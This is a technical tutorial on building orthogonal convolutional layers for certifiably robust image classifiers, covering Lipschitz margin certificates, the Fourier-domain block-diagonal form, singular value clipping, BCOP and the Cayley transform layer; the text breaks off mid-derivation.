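# Orthogonal convolutions built in the Fourier domain with the Cayley transform and the inverse square root

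## How a length-preserving layer certifies a classifier

An orthogonal convolution is a neural network layer that preserves the length of its input, where the length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A convolution, the standard building block of image classifiers, slides small filters across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Researchers make convolutions orthogonal so that a classifier built from them can certify its answers. One run on an image gives a distance, and no altered image within that distance of the original can receive a different answer. Orthogonality has to be built into the layer because ordinary training does not produce it. One family of layers does this in the Fourier domain by splitting the convolution into small matrices, one per frequency, making each of them orthogonal and transforming back. Trockman and Kolter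 (2021) built the Cayley layer this way in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, and the LOT layer followed in 2022.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to see, computed to alter a classifier's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which one defence after another worked against the known attacks and then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. This is why researchers want proofs of robustness. Exact verification of an ordinary network is NP-complete, which rules it out for networks of useful size. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, so it needs many runs, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A certificate from a Lipschitz constant is deterministic and needs only one run.

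### The margin certificate

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. If L is at most 1, f is 1-Lipschitz, which means its output never moves further than its input. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, with or without a fixed bias, is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

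The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of their composition. If g magnifies a change by at most 3 and f by at most 2, then applying g and then f magnifies it by at most 6. The actual maximum can be smaller, because the change that g magnifies most may not come out in the direction that f magnifies most. Because the bound is a product, a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

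A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class t with the highest score. The margin M is the difference between the two highest scores. Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the vector of scores by d, where ‖d‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ by the definition of L. For another class w to overtake t, it must make up at least the margin, so d_w − d_t ≥ M.

The difference d_w − d_t is the inner product of d with a vector of length √2 that has +1 in position w, −1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so d_w − d_t ≤ √2‖d‖ ≤ √2·L‖δ‖. For w to overtake t, ‖δ‖ must therefore be at least M / (√2·L), and any shorter perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged.

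The factor √2 comes from the most a perturbation δ can close the gap between two scores when the scores together can move by at most L‖δ‖. In the worst case, the top score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the competing score rises by the same amount, which closes the gap by √2·L‖δ‖. Moving only one score would close it by L‖δ‖. A factor of 2 would assume that both scores move by the full L‖δ‖, which exceeds the limit and makes the certificate smaller than necessary. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the rule with √2 in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) extended it to other measures of distance in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*.

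With L = 1, a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) needs a margin of about 0.20, 72/255 (0.282) needs about 0.40, and 108/255 (0.424) needs about 0.60. The denominator is 255 because digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales the values to between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a colour image 32 pixels square, it changes each value by about two thirds of a step.

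The rule applies to any network with a known bound L, but for ordinary networks the bound is nearly useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, for a conventionally trained image classifier, the layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. When they trained the same network to enlarge its margins relative to the bound, the factor fell to 1.42 and the median radius rose to 1.02. A large margin also means little by itself. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. For a standard 56-layer network, it starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network certifies the same image to a radius of about 0.24.

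Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because an L that is too small inflates the certified radius and invalidates the proof. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a flawed certifier declared 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robust at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. This is a reason to prefer layers whose constant can be derived algebraically over layers whose constant must be estimated.

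### Certified accuracy

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog" with a wide margin, the certificate guarantees "dog" for every nearby image. The usual measure, certified accuracy at radius r, is therefore the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no change of length up to r alters the answer. For L = 1 and r = 36/255, this is the share of test images whose true class leads every other class by more than 0.20. At r = 0, it equals ordinary accuracy, which the literature calls clean accuracy.

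Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against every possible attack, since an image without a certificate may still be safe. Accuracy measured under actual attacks is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might have succeeded where these failed.

Most comparisons in this literature use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The test set contains 10,000 of these photographs. Trockman and Kolter reported results at 36/255 to match the value used by Li and colleagues and in earlier work on deterministic certificates.

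### Why 1-Lipschitz layers are not enough

In principle, fixing L at 1 does not limit the radius, because doubling every score doubles both M and L and leaves the radius unchanged. In practice, it is hard to reach wide margins under this constraint, and success depends partly on how a layer satisfies it.

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose and I the identity matrix. Equivalently, all its singular values equal 1. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, because ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx = ‖x‖². For complex matrices, the conjugate transpose replaces the transpose, and the matrix is called unitary. A rectangular matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is semi-orthogonal. If it has at least as many rows as columns, it preserves length. If it has fewer rows than columns, it sends some nonzero vectors to zero and can shorten others, but it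 never lengthens a vector. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give short proofs of both cases in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

A 1-Lipschitz matrix may have singular values anywhere between 0 and 1, so it can shrink gradients during training. Training computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, by passing a vector backwards through the network and multiplying it at each linear layer by the transpose of that layer's matrix. A 1-Lipschitz layer can only shorten this vector or preserve its length. If each of twenty layers shortens it by a tenth, about 12% of its length remains after the twenty layers. The trained network then has a slope far below the permitted 1, but the certificate still divides by L = 1, so the certified radius is smaller than the network's actual slope would allow.

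Orthogonal layers avoid losing gradient in the backward pass because the transpose of an orthogonal matrix is also orthogonal. A semi-orthogonal layer with more outputs than inputs preserves length in the forward pass but can lose gradient in the backward pass, and the reverse is true of a layer with fewer outputs than inputs. Li and colleagues point out that in the networks they used, usually only the first layer has more outputs than inputs, so the gradient is preserved through most of the network.

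They also measured the singular values of convolutions in trained networks. Spectral normalization, a common method, divides a convolution by its largest singular value. In the layer they examined, many of the other values had fallen to 0 by the end of training. They build their own orthogonal convolution, BCOP, from small orthogonal pieces in the image domain, which keeps all of its singular values at 1 by design.

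Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) gave a theoretical reason to make weight matrices orthogonal rather than only bound their singular values by 1. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, they considered networks with a single output, weight matrices of largest singular value at most 1, and a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. They proved that one can replace every weight matrix in such a network with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal weights therefore does not reduce the network's expressive power for functions with slope 1 almost everywhere.

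### Activation, loss and shortcuts

A network needs a nonlinear step, called the activation, between its linear layers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It is 1-Lipschitz, but it blocks the gradient wherever it outputs zero. Anil and colleagues studied plain stacks of 1-Lipschitz linear layers with a 1-Lipschitz, monotonic activation that acts on each number separately. They proved that if such a network's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear and so cannot represent even the absolute value function.

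Their remedy was MaxMin, an activation that divides the numbers in a layer into pairs and puts the larger of each pair first, so that (−3, 2, 5, 1) becomes (2, −3, 5, 1). At any given input this only reorders the entries, which preserves length in both directions. MaxMin belongs to a family called GroupSort and uses groups of two. Li and colleagues tested it on estimating a Wasserstein distance, where higher values are better because the target is the largest value any 1-Lipschitz function could attain. With the same BCOP convolutions, MaxMin reached 9.91 and ReLU 8.28. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) has since narrowed the case against ReLU by proving that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region, provided that the layers have residual connections, described below.

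A network with L = 1 does not automatically have wide margins, so the training loss has to encourage them. The hinge loss, or margin loss, sums max(0, κ − (s_t − s_i)) over all wrong classes i, where s_t is the score of the true class. A wrong class contributes nothing once its score is at least κ below that of the true class. Setting κ = √2·L·ε₀ makes this target margin correspond to a certified radius of ε₀. On CIFAR-10, both Li and colleagues and Trockman and Kolter used ε₀ = 0.5, which gives κ ≈ 0.71, roughly three and a half times the margin required for a certificate at 36/255. Changing ε₀ trades clean accuracy against robustness. Trockman and Kolter confirmed an earlier finding that this loss works better here than cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which sets no target margin. Tsuzuku and colleagues had kept a softmax loss but added √2·L·c to every wrong score before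 computing it, where c is the desired radius, which also sets a target margin.

Residual connections add a block's input x to its output f(x), which helps very deep networks to train but can raise the Lipschitz constant. The constant of a sum can be as large as the sum of the constants, so x + f(x) can have constant 2 even if f is 1-Lipschitz, and twenty such blocks in sequence can have a constant of about a million. Trockman and Kolter instead used a weighted average, αf(x) + (1 − α)x, where α is a learned number between 0 and 1. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the constant of this average is at most α + (1 − α) = 1.

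The average keeps the certificate valid but no longer preserves gradients. The average of two different vectors of equal length is shorter than either vector, and if f(x) = −x and α = ½, the block outputs zero for every input. Li and colleagues concluded that a 1-Lipschitz residual block preserves gradients only if f is the identity plus a constant, and they left out residual connections. They also dropped batch normalization, a common step that rescales a layer's output and can break the bound. In their view, orthogonal layers already stabilize training, which is the usual reason for adding residual connections and batch normalization.

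### A convolution as one large matrix

All of this applies to convolutions, because a convolution is linear. An image with c channels and n × n pixels can be written as one vector with cn² entries. The convolution multiplies this vector by a large matrix in which each row holds one filter placed at one position, with zeros everywhere the filter does not reach. The convolution is orthogonal when this matrix is. For 64 channels in and out at 32 × 32 pixels, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536 and has about 4.3 billion entries, far too many to orthogonalize directly at every training step.

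Several methods orthogonalize only a layer's filters, which does not guarantee that the whole convolution is orthogonal. A layer with k × k filters has c_out·c_in·k² weights, where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels. These methods arrange the weights in a small matrix with one filter per row and make that matrix orthogonal. A one-dimensional example shows how the convolution can still fail to be orthogonal.

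A convolution can change a signal's norm even when its reshaped kernel is semi-orthogonal. For example, the one-channel filter (1/√2, 1/√2) reshapes to a single row with norm 1, which is semi-orthogonal. Applied with wraparound to the signal (1, 1, 1, 1), it gives √2 in every position, so it stretches the signal by a factor of √2. Applied to (1, −1, 1, −1), it gives zeros. The singular values of this convolution on four-number signals range from 0 to √2.

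Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* that the test misses the shifted copies of each filter, which are also rows of the large matrix and must be perpendicular to one another. In the example, the filter and its copy one step along overlap in one entry and have inner product ½. Orthogonality of the reshaped kernel is necessary but not sufficient, because it compares filters only at the same position. Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the problem by splitting the computation into two steps. The first copies out the overlapping k × k patches, which multiplies the length of the image by exactly k if the edges wrap around. The second applies the reshaped kernel, which shrinks the result by an amount that depends on the image and need not cancel the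 factor of k. Dividing the kernel by k restores a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the certificate holds, but small singular values remain and gradients can still shrink.

How a convolution pads the edges of the image determines whether a useful orthogonal convolution exists. Zero padding treats every pixel outside the image as zero. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) notes that this is the more common practice. Under circular padding, a filter that runs past one edge continues from the opposite edge, so the operation is a circular convolution.

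Zero padding and orthogonality are nearly incompatible. For a one-dimensional filter (a, b, c) on a single channel, an interior row of the large matrix contains all three weights, so orthogonality requires a² + b² + c² = 1. At one end of the signal, a falls outside and the condition becomes b² + c² = 1. At the other end, c falls outside and it becomes a² + b² = 1. Together these conditions force a = c = 0 and b = ±1, so the filter ignores neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues gave this argument with matrices in place of the three numbers, which extends it to many channels and shows that the layer can only mix channels within a pixel.

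Circular padding removes the obstacle because no row loses any of its weights. Achour and colleagues proved that, with this padding, orthogonal convolutions exist for almost all the layer shapes in practical use. However, the padding mixes pixels from opposite edges of the image. It also makes the rows of the large matrix wrapped shifts of one another for each pair of input and output channels, so a Fourier transform can break the matrix into small ones.

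## Up to 2020: splitting a convolution into one matrix per frequency

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. A circular convolution can strengthen, weaken or shift each wave, but it cannot change the wave's frequency. In the Fourier domain, the convolution's large matrix therefore splits into small independent matrices, one for each frequency. By 2018, three years before the Cayley layer, researchers were using this split to compute a convolution's singular values exactly and reduce the large ones.

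### The discrete Fourier transform

Take a signal of n numbers x_0, …, x_{n−1}, such as one row of pixels. The discrete Fourier transform replaces it with n other numbers, the Fourier coefficients:

x̂_u = Σ_j x_j · e^(−2πi·uj/n), for u = 0, …, n−1

Here i is the square root of −1, and e^(−iθ) = cos θ − i sin θ is a point on the unit circle of the complex plane. As j runs along the signal, this point goes round the circle u times, so x̂_u measures how closely the signal follows a wave with u cycles. The modulus of x̂_u, its distance from zero, gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the wave's position. For n = 4 the only factors that occur are 1, −i, −1 and i:

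- x̂_0 = x_0 + x_1 + x_2 + x_3
- x̂_1 = x_0 − i·x_1 − x_2 + i·x_3
- x̂_2 = x_0 − x_1 + x_2 − x_3
- x̂_3 = x_0 + i·x_1 − x_2 − i·x_3

The transform loses no information, because the signal can be recovered as x_j = (1/n) Σ_u x̂_u · e^(2πi·uj/n). Substituting the definition of x̂_u into the right-hand side gives each entry x_k the weight (1/n) Σ_u e^(2πi·u(j−k)/n). If k = j, every term is 1, so the weight is 1. Otherwise the terms are evenly spaced around the unit circle and sum to 0.

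The unnormalised transform is the n × n matrix F with entries e^(−2πi·uj/n). Writing F* for its conjugate transpose, the same cancellation gives F*F = nI. F therefore multiplies every length by √n, and the matrix U = F/√n is unitary and preserves length.

### The convolution theorem for one channel

Delaying a signal of length n by one position, with its last entry moved to the front, multiplies Fourier coefficient u by e^(−2πi·u/n). This is because each entry is now multiplied by the factor for the next position. The same holds for the entry moved to the front, since the factors repeat after n positions. A delay of p positions multiplies the coefficient by e^(−2πi·up/n).

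A circular convolution with filter w is a weighted sum of delayed copies, y_j = Σ_p w_p·x_{j−p}, with indices that wrap around. Its effect on coefficient u is therefore

ŷ_u = (Σ_p w_p · e^(−2πi·up/n)) · x̂_u = ŵ_u · x̂_u

This result is the convolution theorem. At each frequency, the transform of the output equals the transform of the filter times the transform of the input. With zero padding, the first step of the argument fails because delaying a signal drops its last entry.

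By the theorem, the convolution has matrix C = U* diag(ŵ) U. Multiplying by a unitary matrix on either side leaves singular values unchanged, so the singular values of C are the moduli |ŵ_u|.

On a signal of length 4, the filter (1, 1/2, 0, 0) computes y_j = x_j + ½x_{j−1}. Its unnormalised transform is (1.5, 1 − 0.5i, 0.5, 1 + 0.5i).

| Frequency u | ŵ_u | Singular value | A signal that the filter stretches by this factor |
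|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 − 0.5i | 1.118 | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | 1 + 0.5i | 1.118 | (0, 1, 0, −1) |

An orthogonal convolution would have 1 in every row of the third column. Rescaling the filter cannot achieve that, because the largest singular value is three times the smallest. Spectral normalization divides the filter by 1.5, which leaves singular values of 1, 0.745, 0.333 and 0.745. A maximum of 1 is enough for a certificate, but a gradient at frequency 2 shrinks to a third of its length.

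With a single channel, an exactly orthogonal filter needs more than two entries to mix neighbours. The two-entry filter (a, b, 0, 0) has coefficients a + b at frequency 0 and a − b at frequency 2. Orthogonality requires both to have modulus 1, so a or b must be zero, and the filter then no longer mixes neighbours.

Coefficients 1 and 3 in the table are complex conjugates. For any real filter, ŵ_{n−u} is the conjugate of ŵ_u, because replacing u by n − u reverses the sign of the exponent. Conversely, any spectrum with this symmetry comes from a real filter, by the inverse formula. A method that edits a filter's spectrum must therefore keep the coefficients at u and n − u conjugate, or the layer will output complex numbers.

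Two differences in convention can cause confusion. Deep-learning libraries usually compute Σ_p w_p·x_{j+p}, which for a real filter replaces each ŵ_u by its conjugate and leaves the singular values unchanged. Normalisation matters more, because transforming the example filter with U would halve every coefficient and give the wrong singular values. Trockman and Kolter define a normalised transform, for which the product rule on an n × n image holds only up to a factor of n. Their published code uses the unnormalised transform, which gives the correct scale.

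### Many channels: the block-diagonal form

On an n × n image, a frequency is a pair (u, v), with u cycles down the image and v cycles across. The two-dimensional transform applies the one-dimensional transform to every column and then to every row. Delays in each direction multiply the coefficients as before, so the convolution theorem still holds, with n² frequencies.

A convolutional layer has a separate filter w_ab for each output channel a and input channel b, and it sums over the input channels. Applying the theorem to each term gives

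ŷ_a(u, v) = Σ_b ŵ_ab(u, v) · x̂_b(u, v)

For a fixed frequency this is an ordinary matrix–vector product. Let x̂(u, v) be the vector of all input channels' coefficients at that frequency, and let Ŵ(u, v) be the matrix with entries ŵ_ab(u, v), which has one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Then ŷ(u, v) = Ŵ(u, v)·x̂(u, v). This product mixes channels only within the same frequency.

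To see the effect on the whole layer's matrix C, suppose the layer has c input and c output channels, with the input listed channel by channel. C is then a c × c grid of blocks, and each block C_ab is the n² × n² matrix of a single-channel circular convolution. Let U now be the normalised two-dimensional transform, which is unitary. The proof has two steps.

1. Apply U to every channel separately. This turns each block C_ab into U C_ab U*, which by the one-channel theorem is a diagonal matrix with the n² numbers ŵ_ab(u, v) on its diagonal.
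2. Reorder the coordinates by frequency instead of by channel, so that all c coefficients of the first frequency come first, then all c coefficients of the second, and so on. An entry of the matrix can be nonzero only if its row and column belong to the same frequency, so after the reordering every nonzero entry lies in one of n² blocks of order c along the diagonal. These blocks are the matrices Ŵ(u, v).

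Both steps are unitary, since the reordering is a permutation. If V is their product, then C = V* D V, where D is block-diagonal. For 64 channels at 32 × 32 pixels, this replaces one 65,536 × 65,536 matrix with 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, reducing the number of entries from about 4.3 billion to about 4.2 million.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, proved that the singular values of the layer are those of all the per-frequency matrices taken together. The last step of their proof shows that a singular vector of one per-frequency matrix, with zeros placed at all other frequencies, is a singular vector of the whole matrix. *Fantastic Four* (2019) restates the result for unequal numbers of input and output channels, where the per-frequency matrices are rectangular.

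Since C*C = V* D*D V, C*C is the identity exactly when D*D is, which means Ŵ(u, v)*Ŵ(u, v) = I at every frequency. A circular convolution with as many outputs as inputs is therefore orthogonal if and only if every per-frequency matrix is unitary. With more outputs than inputs, the convolution preserves length if and only if the same equation holds at every frequency. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues gives the weaker result that the convolution is 1-Lipschitz if and only if no per-frequency matrix has a singular value above 1.

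A layer can therefore take arbitrary real filters, transform them, replace each per-frequency matrix with a unitary one and transform back. The result is real if the conjugate matrices at opposite frequencies have conjugate replacements. Any formula made of sums, products, inverses and conjugate transposes with real coefficients has this property. Because of this symmetry, Trockman and Kolter's code processes only 544 of the 1,024 frequencies for a 32 × 32 image and obtains the rest by conjugation.

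The split is exact only for circular padding. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) treats the ordinary case without wraparound, where the circular spectrum is an approximation that needs correcting. On a signal of length 4, the example filter has singular values of about 1.43, 1.22, 0.92 and 0.63 with zero padding, compared with 1.5, 1.118, 1.118 and 0.5 with circular padding.

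Achour and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that lists all the singular values of a layer with stride 2, which computes its output only at every second position. They computed only the largest and the smallest, by repeated multiplication.

### Clipping the singular values

Before 2018, researchers who wanted to control the largest singular value of a convolution relied on approximations. The exact method of Sedghi and colleagues takes two lines of code, one to transform the filters and one to compute the singular values at every frequency. For an n × n image with m channels, computing the singular values directly from the large matrix takes time proportional to n⁶m³. Their method reduces this to about n²m³ when m is large, which is smaller by a factor of about a million for a 32 × 32 image.

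They then used the result to cap the layer's singular values. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as the product of a unitary matrix, a diagonal matrix of singular values and another unitary matrix. Clipping lowers every singular value above a cap to the cap, then multiplies the three matrices back together. Of all matrices with no singular value above the cap, the clipped matrix is closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Clipping the matrix at each frequency keeps the block-diagonal form, so the result is still a circular convolution.

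After clipping, the filter is usually no longer small. Clipping the example filter at 1 changes its spectrum to 1, 0.894 − 0.447i, 0.5 and 0.894 + 0.447i. Transforming back gives the filter (0.822, 0.349, −0.072, −0.099), which has four nonzero entries instead of the original two. On an image, a 3 × 3 kernel can likewise spread to the full n × n.

Sedghi and colleagues restored the small kernel by setting all entries outside the k × k window to zero, but this undoes part of the clipping. In the example it leaves (0.822, 0.349, 0, 0), whose largest singular value is 1.171. A second round of clipping and zeroing lowers this value to 1.085 and a third to 1.043, so the excess over 1 halves each time. Alternating the two steps converges to a small kernel that meets the cap, because each step projects onto a convex set, one that contains the average of any two of its members.

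A rough result was good enough for their purpose. They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and clipped the singular values of its convolutions every 100 steps. Without clipping, the largest singular values lay between 2.5 and 2.8 and the test error was 6.2%. A cap of 1.0 lowered the error to 5.5% and a cap of 0.5 lowered it to 5.3%, while a cap of 0.1 raised it to 6.7%. These results show that clipping helps as a regularizer, but they do not bear on certificates because the network also used batch normalization.

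An orthogonal layer needs a projection that sets every singular value to 1. Clipping only lowers large values, so in the example the smallest singular value stays below 0.5 however often one repeats the clipping. The orthogonal matrices are not a convex set (the average of I and −I is zero), so the convergence guarantee for convex sets no longer applies. Trockman and Kolter, like Li and colleagues before them, found that orthogonalizing a convolution this way took about 50 projections. Training then changes the weights, so the layer stops being orthogonal and one has to repeat the projections.

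### Reshaped kernels and BCOP

Two rival methods avoided the Fourier transform. The one that needs less computation orthogonalizes only the reshaped kernel and divides by a constant to keep the convolution 1-Lipschitz. Parseval networks (2017) encouraged this orthogonality with a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², where W is the weight matrix. Li and colleagues orthogonalized the reshaped matrix directly with Björck's older iteration, which repeatedly replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step moves a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on the Parseval penalty, with the right step size, is exactly one step of this iteration.

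The method controls only the singular values of the reshaped kernel, and the convolution has far more. A reshaped kernel with 64 output channels has at most 64 singular values, whereas the convolution on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536. For the example filter, the reshaped kernel is the single row (1, ½). The method scales this row to length 1, then divides it by √2 because each entry of the signal appears in two overlapping windows. The resulting convolution has singular values of 0.949, 0.707, 0.316 and 0.707. These are all below 1, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz but shrinks every nonzero signal.

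Sedghi and colleagues got the same best accuracy whether they clipped the exact singular values or used the looser method of clipping those of the reshaped kernel. The exact method was faster, taking 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches against 14,490, which they attributed to running the frequencies in parallel. They cautioned that they had tested only one dataset. Their comparison was also limited to ordinary accuracy, which does not require the singular values to equal 1.

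BCOP, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives exact orthogonality with a small kernel. Its basic piece uses a symmetric projector, a matrix P with P = Pᵀ = P², which splits the channel vector at each position into two perpendicular parts. The piece leaves one part in place and shifts the other by one pixel:

y_j = P·x_j + (I − P)·x_{j−1}

Neither action changes the total length. The per-frequency matrix is P + (I − P)·e^(−2πi·u/n), and multiplying it by its conjugate transpose confirms this, giving P + (I − P) = I because P(I − P) = 0. With two channels and all entries of P equal to ½, the matrix is the identity at frequency 0 and swaps the channels at frequency 2 of a length-4 signal. So a two-entry filter can be orthogonal and still mix neighbours once there is a second channel. The calculation holds for every n, so the same kernel is orthogonal on images of any size.

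BCOP composes such pieces in the vertical and horizontal directions, and each pair adds one pixel to the kernel's height and width. A k × k kernel needs 2(k − 1) projectors and one orthogonal matrix, so a 3 × 3 kernel needs four projectors. Björck's iteration keeps the underlying matrices orthogonal during training. This let Li and colleagues train large 1-Lipschitz networks without the repair to the convolution that clipping requires after each step.

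BCOP cannot represent every orthogonal convolution, even among those with k × k kernels. Part of the difficulty is that each projector shifts a whole number of channel directions. Training changes weights continuously, so it cannot change that number and stays in the region where it started. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), which proposed a competing layer, notes that BCOP needs twice as many channels, and so four times as many parameters, to cover all the separate regions. It also objects that 2k − 1 matrices must remain orthogonal throughout training, and that BCOP gives no bound on how much errors in the projectors affect the finished filter. Li and colleagues had themselves shown that the parameterization was incomplete, but exactly which convolutions it leaves out was still unknown when Trockman and Kolter wrote.

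## 2021: the Cayley transform applied at every frequency

Clipping needs repeated repairs during training, and BCOP has to keep several matrices orthogonal at once. Trockman and Kolter avoided both problems with a formula that turns unconstrained weights directly into an orthogonal convolution. At each frequency they form a skew-Hermitian matrix, a complex matrix A with A* = −A, and apply the Cayley transform:

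Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The result is unitary for every such A, so training can change the weights freely. *Remarks on the Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices* (Gallier, 2006) traces the real version of the formula to an 1846 paper by Arthur Cayley. *Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks with Scaled Cayley Transform* (Helfrich, Willmott and Ye, 2017) had already used it for recurrent networks, which apply one weight matrix repeatedly along a sequence.

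### Why the output is unitary

For any square matrix W, the difference A = W − W* is skew-Hermitian, since A* = W* − W = −A. Unlike unitary matrices, skew-Hermitian matrices are closed under addition, so ordinary gradient steps never leave the set. Helfrich and colleagues give this as the method's main attraction for machine learning.

The proofs rest on one identity. For any vector x,

‖(I + A)x‖² = x*(I − A)(I + A)x = x*(I − A²)x = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖²

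The first step uses (I + A)* = I − A, and the last uses −A² = A*A. Three facts follow.

- **I + A is always invertible.** If (I + A)x = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so x = 0.
- **All singular values of I + A are at least 1.** The identity gives ‖(I + A)x‖ ≥ ‖x‖ for every x. The inverse therefore never lengthens a vector.
- **Q is unitary.** Replacing A with −A leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so ‖(I − A)z‖ = ‖(I + A)z‖ for every z. Setting z = (I + A)⁻¹x gives ‖Qx‖ = ‖(I − A)z‖ = ‖(I + A)z‖ = ‖x‖. A square matrix that preserves every length is unitary.

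The second fact matters for numerical accuracy. Inverting an arbitrary matrix can magnify rounding errors without limit, because its smallest singular value can be arbitrarily close to zero. Here the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which determines how much accuracy can be lost, is at most √(1 + ‖A‖²), where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. If the weights are moderate in size, the inverse can be computed accurately in 32-bit arithmetic.

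### Eigenvalues and the slow region

A skew-Hermitian matrix has purely imaginary eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If Av = i·t·v for a real number t, then v is also an eigenvector of Q:

Qv = ((1 − i·t)/(1 + i·t))·v

The numerator and denominator are complex conjugates, so the new eigenvalue has modulus 1. Its angle is −2·arctan(t), which takes every value strictly between −180° and 180° as t ranges over the real numbers. An eigenvalue of −1 would require 1 − i·t = −(1 + i·t), which simplifies to 1 = −1, so no finite A produces it.

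The map is also slow near that missing point. The derivative of 2·arctan(t) is 2/(1 + t²), which falls quickly as t grows:

| t | Angle of the eigenvalue of Q (size) | Change in angle, in radians, per unit change in t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 2 |
| 1 | 90° | 1 |
| 10 | 168.6° | 0.02 |
| 100 | 178.9° | 0.0002 |
| 447 | 179.7° | 0.00001 |

The last row corresponds to an example from Helfrich and colleagues. If A is the real 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and a and −a off the diagonal, then Q is a rotation whose diagonal entries are both (1 − a²)/(1 + a²). For these entries to reach −0.99999, a has to be about 447. Helfrich and colleagues expected gradient descent to learn such a matrix "very slowly, if at all".

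The same slowing appears when one differentiates the whole matrix. Kume and Yamada (2022), in *Generalized Left-Localized Cayley Parametrization for Optimization with Orthogonality Constraints*, use the equivalent form Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I, which contains A only once. A small change dA then changes Q by

dQ = −2(I + A)⁻¹ · dA · (I + A)⁻¹

Both inverses have norm at most 1, so a training step changes Q by at most twice as much as it changes A, whatever the current weights. The drawback is that Q barely responds to changes in directions where A is large. In the eigenbasis of A, the entry of dA that links eigenvalues i·s and i·t shrinks by a factor of √((1 + s²)(1 + t²)).

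Solving the formula for A gives A = (I − Q)(I + Q)⁻¹, which is the Cayley transform with A and Q exchanged. Every unitary matrix without the eigenvalue −1 therefore comes from exactly one skew-Hermitian matrix.

### The layer, line by line

Applying the formula to a whole convolution requires inverting a very large matrix. In the Fourier domain, this becomes inverting one small matrix per frequency. For a convolution with c input and c output channels on an n × n image, Trockman and Kolter's algorithm runs as follows.

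1. Pad the kernel with zeros to n × n and take the Fourier transform of each of its c² filters. This gives a c × c matrix Ŵ at every frequency. Transform each channel of the input in the same way, which gives a vector x̂ at every frequency.
2. At each frequency, form A = Ŵ − Ŵ*.
3. Solve (I + A)z = x̂ for z.
4. Compute ŷ = z − Az.
5. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to every output channel and keep the real part.

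Steps 3 and 4 together multiply x̂ by (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Every operation is differentiable, so standard software can backpropagate through the solve to the kernel. The optimizer updates only unconstrained numbers, and the layer stays orthogonal after every update.

Keeping the real part in step 5 discards nothing except rounding error. Trockman and Kolter's argument compares the frequency-by-frequency computation with the Cayley transform of the full matrix. Let C be the real matrix of the circular convolution with the original kernel, and let K = C − Cᵀ, which is real and skew-symmetric. Let Φ be the unitary matrix that transforms every channel and sorts the coefficients by frequency. Then K = Φ*AΦ, where A now stands for the block-diagonal matrix that holds the small matrices from all frequencies. Since Φ*Φ = I,

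(I − K)(I + K)⁻¹ = Φ*(I − A)Φ · Φ*(I + A)⁻¹Φ = Φ*QΦ

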